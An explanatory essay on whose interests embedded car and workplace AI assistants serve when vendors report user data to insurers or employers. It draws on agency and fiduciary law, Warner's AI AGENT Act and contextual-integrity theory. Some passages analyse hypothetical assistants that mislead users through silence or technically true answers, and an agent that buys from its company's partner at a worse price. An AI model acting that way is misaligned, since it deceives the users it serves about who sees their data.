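# Whom an embedded AI assistant serves when its records are owed to an insurer or employer

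## What an embedded assistant records and who has a claim on it

An embedded assistant is an AI model built into a car, a device or a workplace program. It is the part of the product that people can talk to and ask questions. These assistants spread fast in 2026. GM (2026) announced in April that about 4 million of its American vehicles could take an upgrade to Gemini, Google's assistant. Tesla's cars carry xAI's Grok, and Microsoft builds its Copilot into Word, Outlook and Teams. The cars and programs also keep records of the people who use them. The company that supplies the product (the vendor) may owe some of those records by contract to a third party, which could be an insurer, an employer, a lender or a data broker. That obligation is a reporting duty.

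Suppose a woman drives a leased car with a voice assistant. Under the lease, the vendor must send records of her speeding, hard braking and night trips to an insurer, which bases her premium partly on them. Insurers call this usage-based insurance, and it depends on telematics, the automatic sending of data about a vehicle's use. One evening she asks the car, "Does anyone else see how I drive?" At work, an employee who has been drafting a complaint with the office assistant types, "Can my manager read this chat?" Both want a yes or a no, but the answer depends on contracts and server settings that the assistant may not have access to.

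### From the brake pedal to the insurer

The woman's record begins in the car's sensors. Tesla's *Safety Score* shows how such a record turns into a number, because the company publishes the arithmetic. A Tesla measures up to seven things about manual driving, and all three from the running example are among them: hard braking, speeding (above 85 mph, or far faster than the traffic around) and driving between 11 pm and 4 am. From these Tesla predicts how many collisions the driver would have in a million miles, and converts the prediction into a score. With the figures rounded:

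predicted collisions = 0.328 × 1.259^(hard braking) × 1.040^(speeding) × 1.030^(late-night driving) × four more terms of the same form

score = 118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions

A driver with zero on every measure gets a prediction of 0.328 and a score of 100. With everything else at zero, one unit of hard braking lowers the score to about 95, and one unit of late-night driving lowers it by a little over half a point. The late-night penalty is small, but that measure also shows when she is out of the house, which is a different kind of information from how she brakes.

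The car then keeps a log. In an information notice on connected vehicles, Mercedes-Benz (2025) says that the car holds some data, such as the destinations a driver enters, for a limited time or until some event, and other data, such as radio settings, indefinitely. The car also sends some of the log to a remote server. Mercedes-Benz says that the data may be needed for a connected service, a workshop repair or a third-party service, and that users may also have agreed to share it for product improvement or marketing.

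How a record on the vendor's server can be used depends largely on whether the vendor links it to a particular car or person. Tesla says in its *Customer Privacy Notice* that by default it does not associate driving data with the owner's account or the vehicle identification number. Exceptions include a crash, a repair, the owner's consent, or "another legal basis". Tesla's own insurance cannot work under this default because it prices each policy by how a particular car is driven. Tesla says that each vehicle has its own score, that a new customer starts from an assumed 90, and that the score can then change the premium from month to month. Tesla does not use the score to set premiums in California. The insurer also uses data from the car to settle claims and fight fraud.

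Tesla is both carmaker and insurer, so its data doesn't pass through a middleman. Elsewhere, a data broker may collect records from vendors and sell them to insurers, as happened with General Motors in a case described in a later section. A broker makes the woman's question harder to answer, because the vendor knows that it sent her data to the broker but may not know which insurers bought it.

What she says to the car takes another route. A microphone picks up her words, software turns them into text, and the text usually goes to a server belonging to the vendor or to the model developer, the company that trained the underlying model. In its American privacy notice, Mercedes-Benz classifies voice recordings as vehicle data, along with location and driver behavior. Tesla says it keeps a transcript of each voice command but not the audio, and does not link the transcript to the account. The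 map can create a third record. Google collects GPS location and navigation details through the version of Google Maps built into cars, under its own settings. One drive home can leave records with two or three companies, and a correct answer about one record may be wrong for another.

### What the assistant can know about the report

A language model answers from what it learned in training and from the information available to it at that moment: the conversation, the results of any database or tool it can call, and the system prompt, a set of instructions that the vendor supplies before the user speaks and normally hides from the user. A lease signed last spring is in none of these unless the vendor put it there. Whether the assistant has information about the insurer therefore depends on how the vendor builds it, and vendors can settle this in three ways.

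The assistant may send the report itself. Every Sunday, it summarizes the week's driving and submits the summary to the insurer with a tool the vendor provides. It then has the report's contents and the recipient's identity, so it could answer the woman in full.

A separate unit in the car may instead send the report, and the assistant may know this because the system prompt mentions the insurance program or because it can look up the car's data-sharing settings. The assistant could still answer the driver correctly if she asked about the report, but it could not stop it from being sent.

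The report may also be produced alongside the assistant, on separate hardware and software, without being mentioned in the assistant's input. Gemini in a General Motors car seems to be close to this. According to The Next Web's *GM is building its own in-vehicle AI assistant*, Gemini cannot access the vehicle data that GM holds, and a GM product director described such an assistant as "sitting at the top level of the vehicle". Google advertises vehicle-specific answers, but Agnihotri (2026), in *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter*, describes that information as coming from the owner's manual, which covers the model of car and not anyone's driving.

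An assistant in this last position may still have learned in training that connected cars commonly report to insurers and leasing companies. It can tell the woman that it cannot see her car's data connections, that such reporting is common, and that her lease and the privacy menu will show whether her car does it. If it instead says "No, only you", that is hardly a lie, since nothing in its input contradicts it. But the statement is false, and she has good reason to think a voice from the dashboard is informed about the car.

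### Who agreed to it

The user, meaning whoever drives, works or lives with the assistant, is often not the person who accepted the terms. Carmakers know this and tend to make the customer responsible for dealing with it. The German privacy notice for Mercedes-Benz's connected services (2025) says the company may process data about people who drive the car without being registered, and it obliges the customer to inform them and obtain any consent the law requires. Tesla likewise makes the owner responsible for confirming that occupants consent to the feature that lets a car listen for sounds such as sirens. Few owners are likely to go through a data notice with a relative before lending them the car.

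Because Tesla's score belongs to the vehicle, a son who brakes hard can raise his mother's premium, and the record alone does not show which of them was driving. A second owner may drive for years under sharing settings the first owner chose. If a passenger asks an assistant a question under the owner's login, the question may stay in the owner's history, where the owner can read it later. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy*, which is about assistants that act on a person's behalf, asks more generally what happens to "your data, your family's data, or your employer's data".

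Employees have the least say in what is recorded. The employer buys the software, an administrator decides what it logs, and any agreement the employee gave was usually part of taking the job. If the woman in the example signed her own lease, she at least had the clause in front of her, but the employee asking about the chat may never have seen a document that mentions it.

### Telling, refusing and silent compliance

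Telling means informing the user of what the product reports and to whom. The assistant can do this unprompted, for example on the first drive, or only when someone asks.

An assistant can refuse to record data or pass them on only if it does the recording or sending itself. If a separate telematics unit transmits the woman's braking data, the insurer will have them by the end of the month even if the assistant objects. Much of the argument over whether an assistant should refuse therefore concerns a minority of the products now on sale, though that share should grow as vendors give assistants more to do.

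Silent compliance means passing on the data without telling the user. The term can also describe an assistant that can see the report go out and says nothing, because the effect on the user is the same.

An assistant can withhold information to different degrees, and model developers such as OpenAI publish rules that bear on how much a vendor may have it withhold. If the woman never asks about data sharing and the assistant never raises it, the assistant has merely not volunteered the information. If she asks and it replies that it cannot discuss data sharing and that she should look at her lease, it has declined to answer. She still doesn't know about the insurer, but she knows there is a document to check. The assistant lies if it tells her that nobody else sees her driving data when its system prompt includes the insurance program.

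An assistant can also mislead users with a true statement. "Your conversations with me are anonymous to the carmaker" may be accurate, but as a reply to a question about driving, it would leave most people believing the wrong thing. Silent compliance becomes deception when the assistant leads the user to believe that there is no report, even if everything it says is true.

An assistant that declines to say whether it reports to an insurer can still reveal that it does. If a vendor's assistants say "no" in cars that report nothing and "I can't discuss that" in cars that report to an insurer, anyone who has heard both replies can infer what the second one means. To keep the secret without lying, the vendor would have to make the assistant decline in every car, including those where "no" would be true and welcome.

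### What the makers of current assistants say they log

Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) covers Gemini in cars, both in Android Auto and built into the dashboard. By default, Google saves what people ask, what Gemini answers and a rough location, and deletes them after 18 months; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no deletion. Human reviewers read some of the chats. Google disconnects those from the account and keeps them for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. When the "Keep activity" setting is off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours. Recording can start a few seconds before the wake phrase, and a noise that sounds like the phrase can trigger it.

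A Gemini user can also ask "What do you know about me?" and, where the feature is available, get a summary of what the assistant remembers. The summary covers only Gemini's memory, though a driver could easily mistake it for the whole record. The carmaker holds the braking and speed data. GM requires drivers to connect to OnStar, its connected-car service, before they can use Gemini, so any GM car in which someone is talking to Gemini is also connected to GM.

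GM is preparing a second assistant that could have access to more information. Perez, in *GM Is Turning OnStar Into An AI Assistant For Your Car*, reported on October 21, 2026 that the OnStar AI Assistant would reach the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq "in the coming months" and could draw on information about the vehicle itself. The Next Web adds that it will understand driving patterns and that Gemini will stay in the car alongside it. The woman could then ask either assistant her question, but only the OnStar assistant would have her driving data, and it could answer her only if GM also lets it see where the data go.

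In a Tesla she would be asking Grok. Tesla says that xAI processes those conversations under xAI's own privacy notice, that they stay anonymous to Tesla, and that nobody needs an account to use Grok. Tesla's help page, *Grok*, still said in a copy from April 2026 that Grok did not give the car commands. That was out of date by July, as Hart (2026) reported in *Tesla's free Summer update lets Grok control your car*. Being able to control the car does not by itself let Grok see the insurance file.

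Tesla also describes how it shares driving records differently in two documents. On a short summary page, it promises that it never sells driving history and shares information about customers only "with your approval". Its full notice allows it to share information with the car's owner, an employer or a fleet operator when the driver is not the owner, "as authorized by local law", and limited information with leasing and insurance companies involved in the purchase, lease or service. If a vendor gave its assistant only the summary page to answer from, the assistant would accurately repeat that page by telling a woman in a leased car that nothing is shared without her approval.

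The documentation is much more definite about the employee's case. Microsoft stores Copilot prompts and responses in the user's mailbox and captures them in the company's audit log, which can also show when the exchange took place, in which program, and which files Copilot opened. Microsoft's standard audit service includes this logging at no extra charge for its own assistants. The employee will not find the copies by browsing Outlook. In *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, davidrobbins (2026) writes that the prompts are in a hidden folder, with further copies kept for compliance purposes. Authorized staff can search a mailbox for Copilot activity and export the results as evidence in a legal case. Another tool scans prompts for harassment, threats or sensitive information, replacing usernames with pseudonyms by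 default, and administrators can switch on a ready-made policy to "detect unethical behavior in AI". The employer sets how long these records are kept, and where several retention rules apply, the longest period is used.

Being an employee's manager does not in itself give someone access to the employee's Copilot chats. Only members of a particular role group can read prompts in Microsoft's monitoring reports, and the company decides who belongs to it, which could include the manager. Copilot could give the employee a fair answer without knowing who holds that role, by saying that the company keeps the conversation and that people it authorizes can read it. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that governments should make platforms disclose who can read stored conversations and under what conditions. Microsoft has already published most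 of this information for Copilot, in pages written for administrators.

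## What agency and fiduciary law say about serving two parties

The vendor of the leased car has obligations to both the driver and the insurer. Courts have long dealt with people in that position, such as a broker who takes fees from both the buyer and the seller. U.S. courts do this mainly through agency law, the rules for anyone who acts on someone else's behalf. The standard summary of those rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006). It is not a statute, but judges often follow its wording.

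The Institute defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. Because the relationship is fiduciary, the agent must put the principal's interests first.

### What an agent owes a principal

An agent owes the principal loyalty "in all matters connected with the agency relationship". Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, give the example of a client willing to pay $10,000 for 100 widgets. The client's agent buys them for $9,000, charges the client $10,000 and keeps the difference. The agent has breached the duty of loyalty, even though the client got the widgets at the expected price.

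Narrower duties follow from this one. An agent may not use the position to gain a material benefit from a third party, and may not pass on the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, add the common-law duty to disclose facts material to the relationship. They also point out that a lawyer who trades stocks on a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing.

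Suppose the woman in the leased car employed a secretary who rode with her and whom the insurer paid to mail it a summary of her driving every Sunday. If the woman had not agreed to this, the secretary would breach the duty of confidentiality by sending the summary and the ban on outside benefits by taking the money. If the woman asked who else knew how she drove and the secretary kept quiet, the secretary would also breach the duty of disclosure.

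Her consent could excuse the sending and the payment, but the American Law Institute requires the agent to act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact that the agent knows, or should know, would reasonably affect her judgment. Her consent must also concern a specific act, or a type of act that she could reasonably expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. A blanket agreement to whatever the agent later decides to do would not seem to qualify.

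### Serving two principals at once

An agent may serve two principals, as when a couple selling their house appoints one agent. When the principals are on opposite sides, however, the agent may not deal with either of them "as or on behalf of an adverse party" without that principal's informed consent.

An agent who acts for both sides of a transaction must also tell each principal about the other, disclose any other facts that would reasonably affect that principal's judgment, and treat both fairly and in good faith. The agent may leave out a fact only if the principal has indicated that he or she already knows it or does not want to know it.

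These rules let an agent serve both sides only if both have agreed to it knowing the relevant facts. An agent who hides one client from the other commits a breach, even if the agent treats both well in every other respect.

### Why the duties would fall on the vendor

A language model cannot be an agent in this legal sense. The definition requires two persons and the agent's consent, and software is not a legal person. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that the law treats software as an instrument of the person using it, and that nobody could enforce a duty of loyalty against a program because it has no assets to pay a judgment. Riedl and Desai add that financial and even criminal penalties help deter human agents from misbehaving but do not apply to programs.

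That leaves the companies as the possible holders of these duties. The vendor is the obvious candidate because it decides what the assistant can see, what it may say and where the records go. The model developer is also a candidate where it keeps some of that control, as Google does over stored Gemini conversations. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that the duties fall on whoever exercises the control, and that companies sharing control share the duties. On his account, a company that sets the training objectives owes users loyalty in setting them, and a company that controls monitoring and later changes owes users care and good faith in those tasks.

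Under present law, though, the vendor is probably not the driver's agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly, and customers don't have that control over the companies behind their assistants. The driver has no say in how the carmaker runs its servers, even though she can tell the car to find a gas station. The brief therefore treats agency law as a template for a duty that a legislature or regulator would have to impose.

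### Applying the rule to the leased car

Suppose a legislature had done that, and the vendor owed the woman an agent's duties. She and the insurer are parties to a transaction in which she wants a lower premium and the insurer wants a higher one. The vendor supplies evidence that sets the premium, so it would need consent from both of them.

The woman would have to agree that the vendor may act for the insurer in this matter. To agree properly, she would need to know which measurements the vendor sends and how often, whether they can raise her premium, whether the insurer pays for them, and whether she can decline. A lease clause that named the insurer and listed speeding, hard braking and night trips could meet the standard if the vendor also explained the effect on her premium. A clause that let the vendor share data with "selected partners" probably could not meet it.

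Agents have some implied authority to make the choices a task requires. In another of Riedl and Desai's examples, an agent told to send a document by overnight mail may choose the courier. Similarly, a driver who asks for directions lets the vendor use her location to work out the route. The vendor might argue that she also authorized the report by using the car's connected services, but no task she gives the car requires a report to her insurer.

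The insurer would also have to consent. It would need to know that the vendor also acts for the driver, and that the assistant will therefore answer her questions about the report and may advise her on improving her score. The insurer could reasonably object, because a driver who learns that night trips count against her may take another car after 11 pm, and her record would then make her look safer than she is.

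The vendor could hardly rely on the exception for facts that the principal already knows once the woman asks the car, "Does anyone else see how I drive?" The vendor could argue that she knows about the insurer because she signed the lease, but her question shows that she doesn't know and would like to. If the assistant dodged the question, the vendor would be in breach.

When the carmaker is also the insurer, as Tesla is, there would be no second principal. The company itself would be the adverse party in its dealings with the driver, and only the driver's consent would count.

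The woman's son, who sometimes borrows the car, has not appointed anyone to act for him, so he is not a principal and nobody owes him a duty of loyalty under agency law. His mother can consent for herself, but her signature does not show that he agreed to anything. Any protection he has would come from privacy law or from the contract terms that require the customer to inform other drivers.

A vendor that lacked either party's consent would have to stop acting for one side. It could refuse to send the report, or it could stop presenting the assistant as the driver's helper and tell the driver that it works for the insurer in this matter. It could not send the report without telling the driver, because the secrecy would itself be a breach.

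### Proposals to make the companies fiduciaries

Since agency law probably does not bind the vendor, several writers want to create the duty directly. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating online services that hold people's data as "information fiduciaries", with duties modeled on those of doctors and lawyers. Three proposals from 2026 apply this idea to AI assistants but differ on what gives rise to the duty.

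For Genasci Smith and colleagues it is delegated authority. A model developer or vendor would owe loyalty only when an AI agent under its control acts on a user's behalf, and only within the scope of that task. The brief borrows this limit from the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, a pensions law that makes a company a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. The proposal would start with sectors such as healthcare and finance and would impose four obligations:

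- to disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees;
- not to steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- to use data from the interaction only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use;
- to get the user's express approval before certain high-stakes actions.

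The limit on data use matters most to the woman in the car. If she tells the assistant that she is exhausted and asks for the nearest hotel, the vendor could use the remark to find one but could not pass it to the insurer without her consent. Her braking record is a harder case, because a sensor makes it whether or not she speaks to the assistant, and she has delegated nothing to the sensor. Read strictly, the proposal would not protect that record, which is the data the insurer wants.

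Lange argues that a company becomes a fiduciary when it undertakes to act in someone's interest and that person reasonably relies on it. Design alone can amount to such an undertaking, because an assistant that seems attentive and concerned invites reliance even if the terms of service disclaim it. The undertaking is stronger if the company built the system for advice or support, if users confide a lot in it, and if they are meant to use it for a long time. A commuter who talks to the same assistant every day of a three-year lease would have a fair claim, but a son who borrows the car for an afternoon would not.

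Lange derives four duties from this relationship: loyalty, care, good faith and candor. Candor includes advance notice of material changes, so a vendor that added an insurer through a software update in the second year of the lease would have to tell the woman before the first report went out. Loyalty forbids the company to put its own interests or a third party's ahead of hers, and a conflict of interest can breach this duty even if it harms no one. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits, which is a breach even if the venture succeeds. By this reasoning, a vendor could not excuse a secret report by showing that it had lowered the woman's premium.

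Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, ties the duty to human-like design, which leads people to treat an assistant as an adviser. An assistant under this duty would not give a user's information to third parties without explicit permission, except in extraordinary circumstances such as a criminal investigation. The company would have to disclose any conflict of interest, eliminate it or have the assistant decline to help. Erickson's example is a user who asks a platform funded by payday lenders for advice on small-business loans. An assistant whose vendor reports to an insurer would face a similar conflict if a driver asked it which policy to buy.

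One objection is that an assistant is only a tool, and nobody expects loyalty from a hammer, a stove or a car. Erickson answers that the duty would bind the companies that design and deploy the assistant, and that a hammer does not advise its owner on every part of life. The comparison to a car is also weaker now that carmakers sell cars that give advice.

Riedl and Desai think that training models to be helpful, honest and harmless, as developers already do, does not cover loyalty. They imagine a user who wants to buy something for less than $500. The AI agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys it for $450 because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The agent has completed the task within budget and may have said nothing false, but a human who did this would have violated the duty of loyalty. Riedl and Desai call this the agentic loyalty problem, and a later section describes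 experiments that test for it.

### What the AI AGENT Act would forbid

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed a duty of this kind in the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). His office describes a system in which AI agents act "with a duty of loyalty to their user" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Warner released a discussion draft on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. The Senate referred it the same day to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending. Genasci Smith and colleagues still called it a discussion draft in August, after Warner had introduced it. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

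The June text, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would bar an agent from managing a user's accounts or purchases in a way that benefits the agent to the user's detriment, causes the user foreseeable harm, or goes against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. The agent could share the user's data only as far as the delegated service reasonably requires, and could not use or share the data for advertising, behavioral profiling, sale or "any other secondary commercial purpose". It would also have to keep a real-time record of its actions and show it to the user on request. If the woman's assistant sent the insurance report itself and had to keep such a record, she could look up what it had sent.

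The draft differs from agency law on consent. Under agency law, a principal can ordinarily consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or "any form of user consent" could waive the agent's duties, and Davis Wright Tremaine describes the duties in the introduced bill as non-waivable too. One reason for such a rule is that people often agree to terms they have not read. Genasci Smith and colleagues also doubt that disclosure is enough. But a careful driver may want her insurer to see her record so that she can get a discount. The draft might still allow this if she had asked the agent to get her the discount, since sharing the record would then be necessary for the service.

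None of this would stop the reporting that her lease provides for. The draft covers only software that a user expressly authorizes to deal with a large online platform, meaning one with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. It could cover a car assistant that orders groceries for her from such a platform, but it would not cover the unit that sends her braking data to the insurer. It also seems not to cover an office assistant that an employer installs for work on internal documents.

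For the agents the bill covers, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, could remove a company from the register of approved providers. Under the draft, it would also count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorization. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, an analysis of the June text, adds that the prerequisites for agents to deal with platforms privately and securely are not yet in place.

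### Loyalty to users and to shareholders

In a 2019 critique of Balkin's proposal, Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that a company's directors already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, so they cannot also be loyal to users if the company makes its money by exploiting users' data. Lange lists two other objections from the same debate: a fiduciary duty is hard to enforce at the scale of a large platform, and the fiduciary label may make stronger measures less likely.

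Genasci Smith and colleagues reply that companies in healthcare and finance already owe both kinds of duty, and that their duties to patients and clients sometimes override those to shareholders. Lange adds that loyalty allows a company to profit, but not by sacrificing its users' interests. A company must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can. Otherwise it must neutralize the conflict, for example by separating the staff responsible for engagement figures from those who make decisions affecting users. If neither works, it must give up the activity.

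The argument about shareholders seems weaker when applied to a carmaker than to a social network. A network that depends on targeted advertising would lose most of its income if it stopped exploiting data, but a carmaker that stopped selling driving records would still sell cars. The more serious conflict in the leased car is between the driver and the insurer, and agency law offers a workable solution, which is to get informed consent from both.

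The worry about enforcement is harder to dismiss, because Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that users would not see most breaches and would typically lose little from each, so private lawsuits would not be enough. For example, a driver's premium might rise by a few dollars a month because of a report the driver never heard of. The brief also asks Congress to make companies report harmful incidents to the FTC, but a vendor that regards the insurance report as routine may see no incident to report.

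### When the employer is the principal

The employee who is drafting a complaint with the office assistant has a weaker claim to its loyalty. The employer is the vendor's customer, so if the vendor is anyone's agent, it is the employer's. The American Law Institute describes an employee as an agent whose principal controls "the manner and means" of the work, so the employee also owes the employer a duty of loyalty. Lange notes that an employer's power over its staff does not make it a fiduciary toward them.

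The 2026 proposals do little to change this. Genasci Smith and colleagues confine their proposed duty to consumer settings, and Warner's bill also concerns consumers. Lange's proposal offers employees slightly more, because it includes regularly used productivity platforms among the systems that can create a fiduciary relationship. But Lange assigns duties according to control, and at work the employer controls much of the monitoring. The duties might then fall partly on the employer, who is not a fiduciary merely by employing someone, and the paper does not resolve this problem.

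Even so, the employer is not entitled, as principal, to have the assistant deceive people. An agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, so agency law would not oblige the vendor to mislead the employee where fraud, privacy or employment law prohibits it. Loyalty to the employer also does not require the vendor to let the employee think that the assistant is acting for her.

Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a company's lawyer must tell an employee that the company is the client when the employee's interests conflict with the company's. The lawyer stays loyal to the company, and the employee finds out in time to be careful. Before helping an employee with a complaint, an office AI assistant could similarly explain who can read the chat.

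## Arguments for telling the user, for refusing and for complying silently

Agency law probably does not bind the vendor of the leased car today, so what the assistant should do about the insurance report is mostly an ethical question. There are serious arguments for telling the driver, for refusing to send the report and for sending it silently, but some of them weaken once she asks, "Does anyone else see how I drive?"

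### Telling

People cannot agree to something they don't know about. If the woman knows that an insurer receives her speeding, hard braking and night trips, she can look for a lease without that clause, dispute a wrong reading, or warn her son before he borrows the car. Otherwise, her premium may rise without her having had the chance to do any of these. *How Safe Is Your Data in Connected and Autonomous Cars* (2026), a survey of the data that connected cars collect, similarly argues that voluntary sharing becomes harder to distinguish from exploitation when drivers don't know how much their cars share.

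A silent or evasive assistant can also mislead people more than a privacy policy that nobody reads. *Privacy and modern cars through a dual lens* (2021) suggests that carmakers' policies do not reach drivers well. A driver who has never opened the policy probably has no firm belief about who gets her data, but if she asks the car and hears something reassuring, she will have a false belief and will probably stop looking. Even if she never asks, she may assume that an assistant that warns her about tire pressure would also tell her if an insurer were getting her data.

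Lange warns that a system can represent more to its user than the company behind it actually maintains. The clearest evidence comes from an AI companion app whose active users rated their bond with it as closer than the one with their closest human friend. Few drivers will feel that close to a dashboard assistant, but they can still believe what it tells them about data.

Another reason to tell the user is that a vendor that hides the report gives up the best public justification for it. Supporters of usage-based insurance say that it makes people drive better, and *Exploring the Resistance to Data Technology* (Ben-Shahar 2023) cites estimates of roughly 30% fewer fatal accidents. But drivers can respond to monitoring only if they know about it. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet 2011) notes that an insurer that sorts its customers without their knowledge does nothing to make them more careful.

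The insurer could object that a driver who knows about the measure will game it. Some of her changes, such as braking earlier, will be ones the insurer wants. Others will improve only the score. She might run a yellow light, for example, because stopping for it would register as hard braking. This is a real problem, but it comes mostly from knowing how the score works. The assistant can tell her that an insurer receives her braking record without telling her how many points she loses for a hard stop. Tesla publishes its whole formula and still prices insurance with the score, so it is hard to argue that the existence of a report has to stay secret.

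Gaming the records is a more serious worry when they go to an employer. An employee leaking trade secrets will avoid the office assistant if she knows the company can search her chats. But a general statement that the company keeps and can search chats does not reveal who is under investigation.

Drivers may also soon ignore a notice that appears at the start of every trip (a later section covers how well disclosures work in practice). This is a reason to notify them rarely, perhaps on the first drive and again when the data or the recipient changes, but it doesn't justify withholding an answer from a driver who asks.

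The hardest objection is that the assistant may not know what the contract says. If it wrongly tells a driver that her insurer receives its records, she may cancel her policy over a report that doesn't exist. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes a technical remedy, the confine-or-declare principle. The AI service keeps a user's data confidential by default, including anything derived from it, such as summaries and search queries. Before the service discloses any of this to the provider or a third party, a separate ledger must record whose data it is, its exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason. The user can then inspect the entry, and the agent can keep working while the user is offline.

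An assistant with access to such a ledger could answer the woman by reading her the latest entry. The proposal covers what users give to an AI service, so a carmaker would have to extend it to the braking sensor. Without a ledger like this, an assistant with no information about the lease can still say so and tell her where to look.

### Whether the insurer should have the data at all

If the assistant tells the woman about the report, she may reasonably reply that her braking is none of the insurer's business. One influential way to assess that reply is Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, introduced in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under this theory, a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting in which the information arose.

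In a later restatement, Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. Secrecy is not the aim. Patients tell doctors about their symptoms, and nobody loses any privacy, because medicine works that way. To describe a flow fully, one has to specify five things: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information moves. That condition could be consent, confidentiality, a legal requirement or a sale. Here are two flows that begin with the same sensor:

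| | Repairing the brakes | Pricing the insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | the driver | the driver |
| Type of information | hard braking | hard braking |
| Sender | the car | the vendor |
| Recipient | a repair workshop | an insurer |
| Transmission principle | for the repair only | under a clause in the lease |

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, explain that changing even one of the five parameters of an information flow creates a different flow, which needs its own justification. By that standard, a driver who lets a workshop read her braking data has not thereby agreed to let an insurer have it. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) calls the transfer of legitimately held information into a setting with different norms "contextual migration". In its example, an assistant learns something while giving health advice and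 later uses it when drafting an email to a colleague.

A new flow of information that breaks an old norm is suspect, but it may still be acceptable. Nissenbaum would weigh the interests of everyone affected, then ethical and political values such as fairness and autonomy, and then the purposes of the setting. People drive to get somewhere safely, which counts in favor of a braking report that makes drivers more careful. The record of night trips is harder to defend. A nurse on the late shift can't choose her hours, so the report raises her premium without making her any safer. On this analysis, an insurer might be entitled to the braking data but not to the record of night trips.

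The case of the employee's complaint is clearer. Nissenbaum points out that patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Similarly, a company's complaints procedure will not work for long if managers can read drafts of complaints about themselves.

Consent is only one transmission principle among many in this theory, so the woman's signature does not show that the report is appropriate. A flow of information can also be appropriate without consent, as when a doctor reports an infectious disease against the patient's wishes.

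Diamantis argues in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* that the theory would favor companies if courts adopted it. Each side can describe the setting in its own way. Defenders of privacy compare a search engine to a public library, while Google could say that its users are consumers of a service. In the leased car, the driver would call the setting private travel, and the insurer would call it insurance, where applicants have always had to disclose accidents. The theory also does not rank the values a judge would have to weigh. And practices that survive a challenge can become norms. If cars reported to insurers for ten years, drivers would come to expect it, and the theory's presumption in favor of established norms would then protect the reporting.

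*What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) also objects that the theory deals only with data that have a clear meaning, and Nissenbaum accepts that its norms don't cover bare GPS coordinates or signals from motion detectors. This gap matters for cars because a raw accelerometer reading means little, but a vendor can infer from many of them that someone brakes hard. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) concedes that no norm governs some flows, so whether they are appropriate may be indeterminate. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether to revise, supplement or replace the theory for AI agents, which may work in many settings at once.

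The theory is better at showing what has changed than at deciding whether the change is acceptable. Cheon and colleagues partly avoid this problem by openly assuming that conversations with an AI serve to produce replies and that the company must justify any other use. They admit that this is a moral choice, not one derived from what users expect. A similar rule for cars would require the vendor to justify sending the insurer a report, which it could hardly do while hiding the report from the driver.

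### Refusing

The argument for refusing is most convincing when the user never agreed to the report, as with the woman's son, who signed nothing. If the assistant tells him about the insurer when he is already on the freeway, he can either pull over or let the recording continue, and neither is a good option. An assistant that could leave his trip out of the report would give him protection that a notice can't.

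Refusing also makes sense when the use is unlawful. Ben-Shahar writes that California does not let insurers set premiums using driving factors other than mileage. If a vendor told the assistant to send braking scores to an insurer for pricing policies in California, the assistant would be helping the insurer break the law, whatever the lease said. The same would hold if a manager wanted the employee's draft to punish her for a legally protected complaint.

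Outside such cases, refusing can hurt the person it is meant to protect. If the woman did sign the lease, an assistant that withheld the data might put her in breach of it, and the leasing company could charge her a fee or take back the car over a decision she did not make. She could also lose an insurance discount. Ben-Shahar cites a study in which drivers who enrolled in a monitoring program received discounts averaging 12%, or $96 a year on an $800 premium, for as long as they stayed with the insurer. *Privacy and modern cars through a dual lens* describes research in which drivers were willing to give up some privacy for a small payment. Drivers should be free to accept that bargain even if whoever writes a refusal rule thinks it is a bad one.

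Other people also rely on the record. Someone injured in a crash may need the speed data to prove who caused it. Careful drivers want insurers to distinguish them from reckless ones. Without driving data, insurers use cruder evidence, such as credit history. Ben-Shahar reports that people with poor credit pay on average 122% more for car insurance than people with the best credit, a difference of $1,566 a year. People on low incomes also tend to drive less, so they subsidize wealthier drivers when premiums don't depend on mileage.

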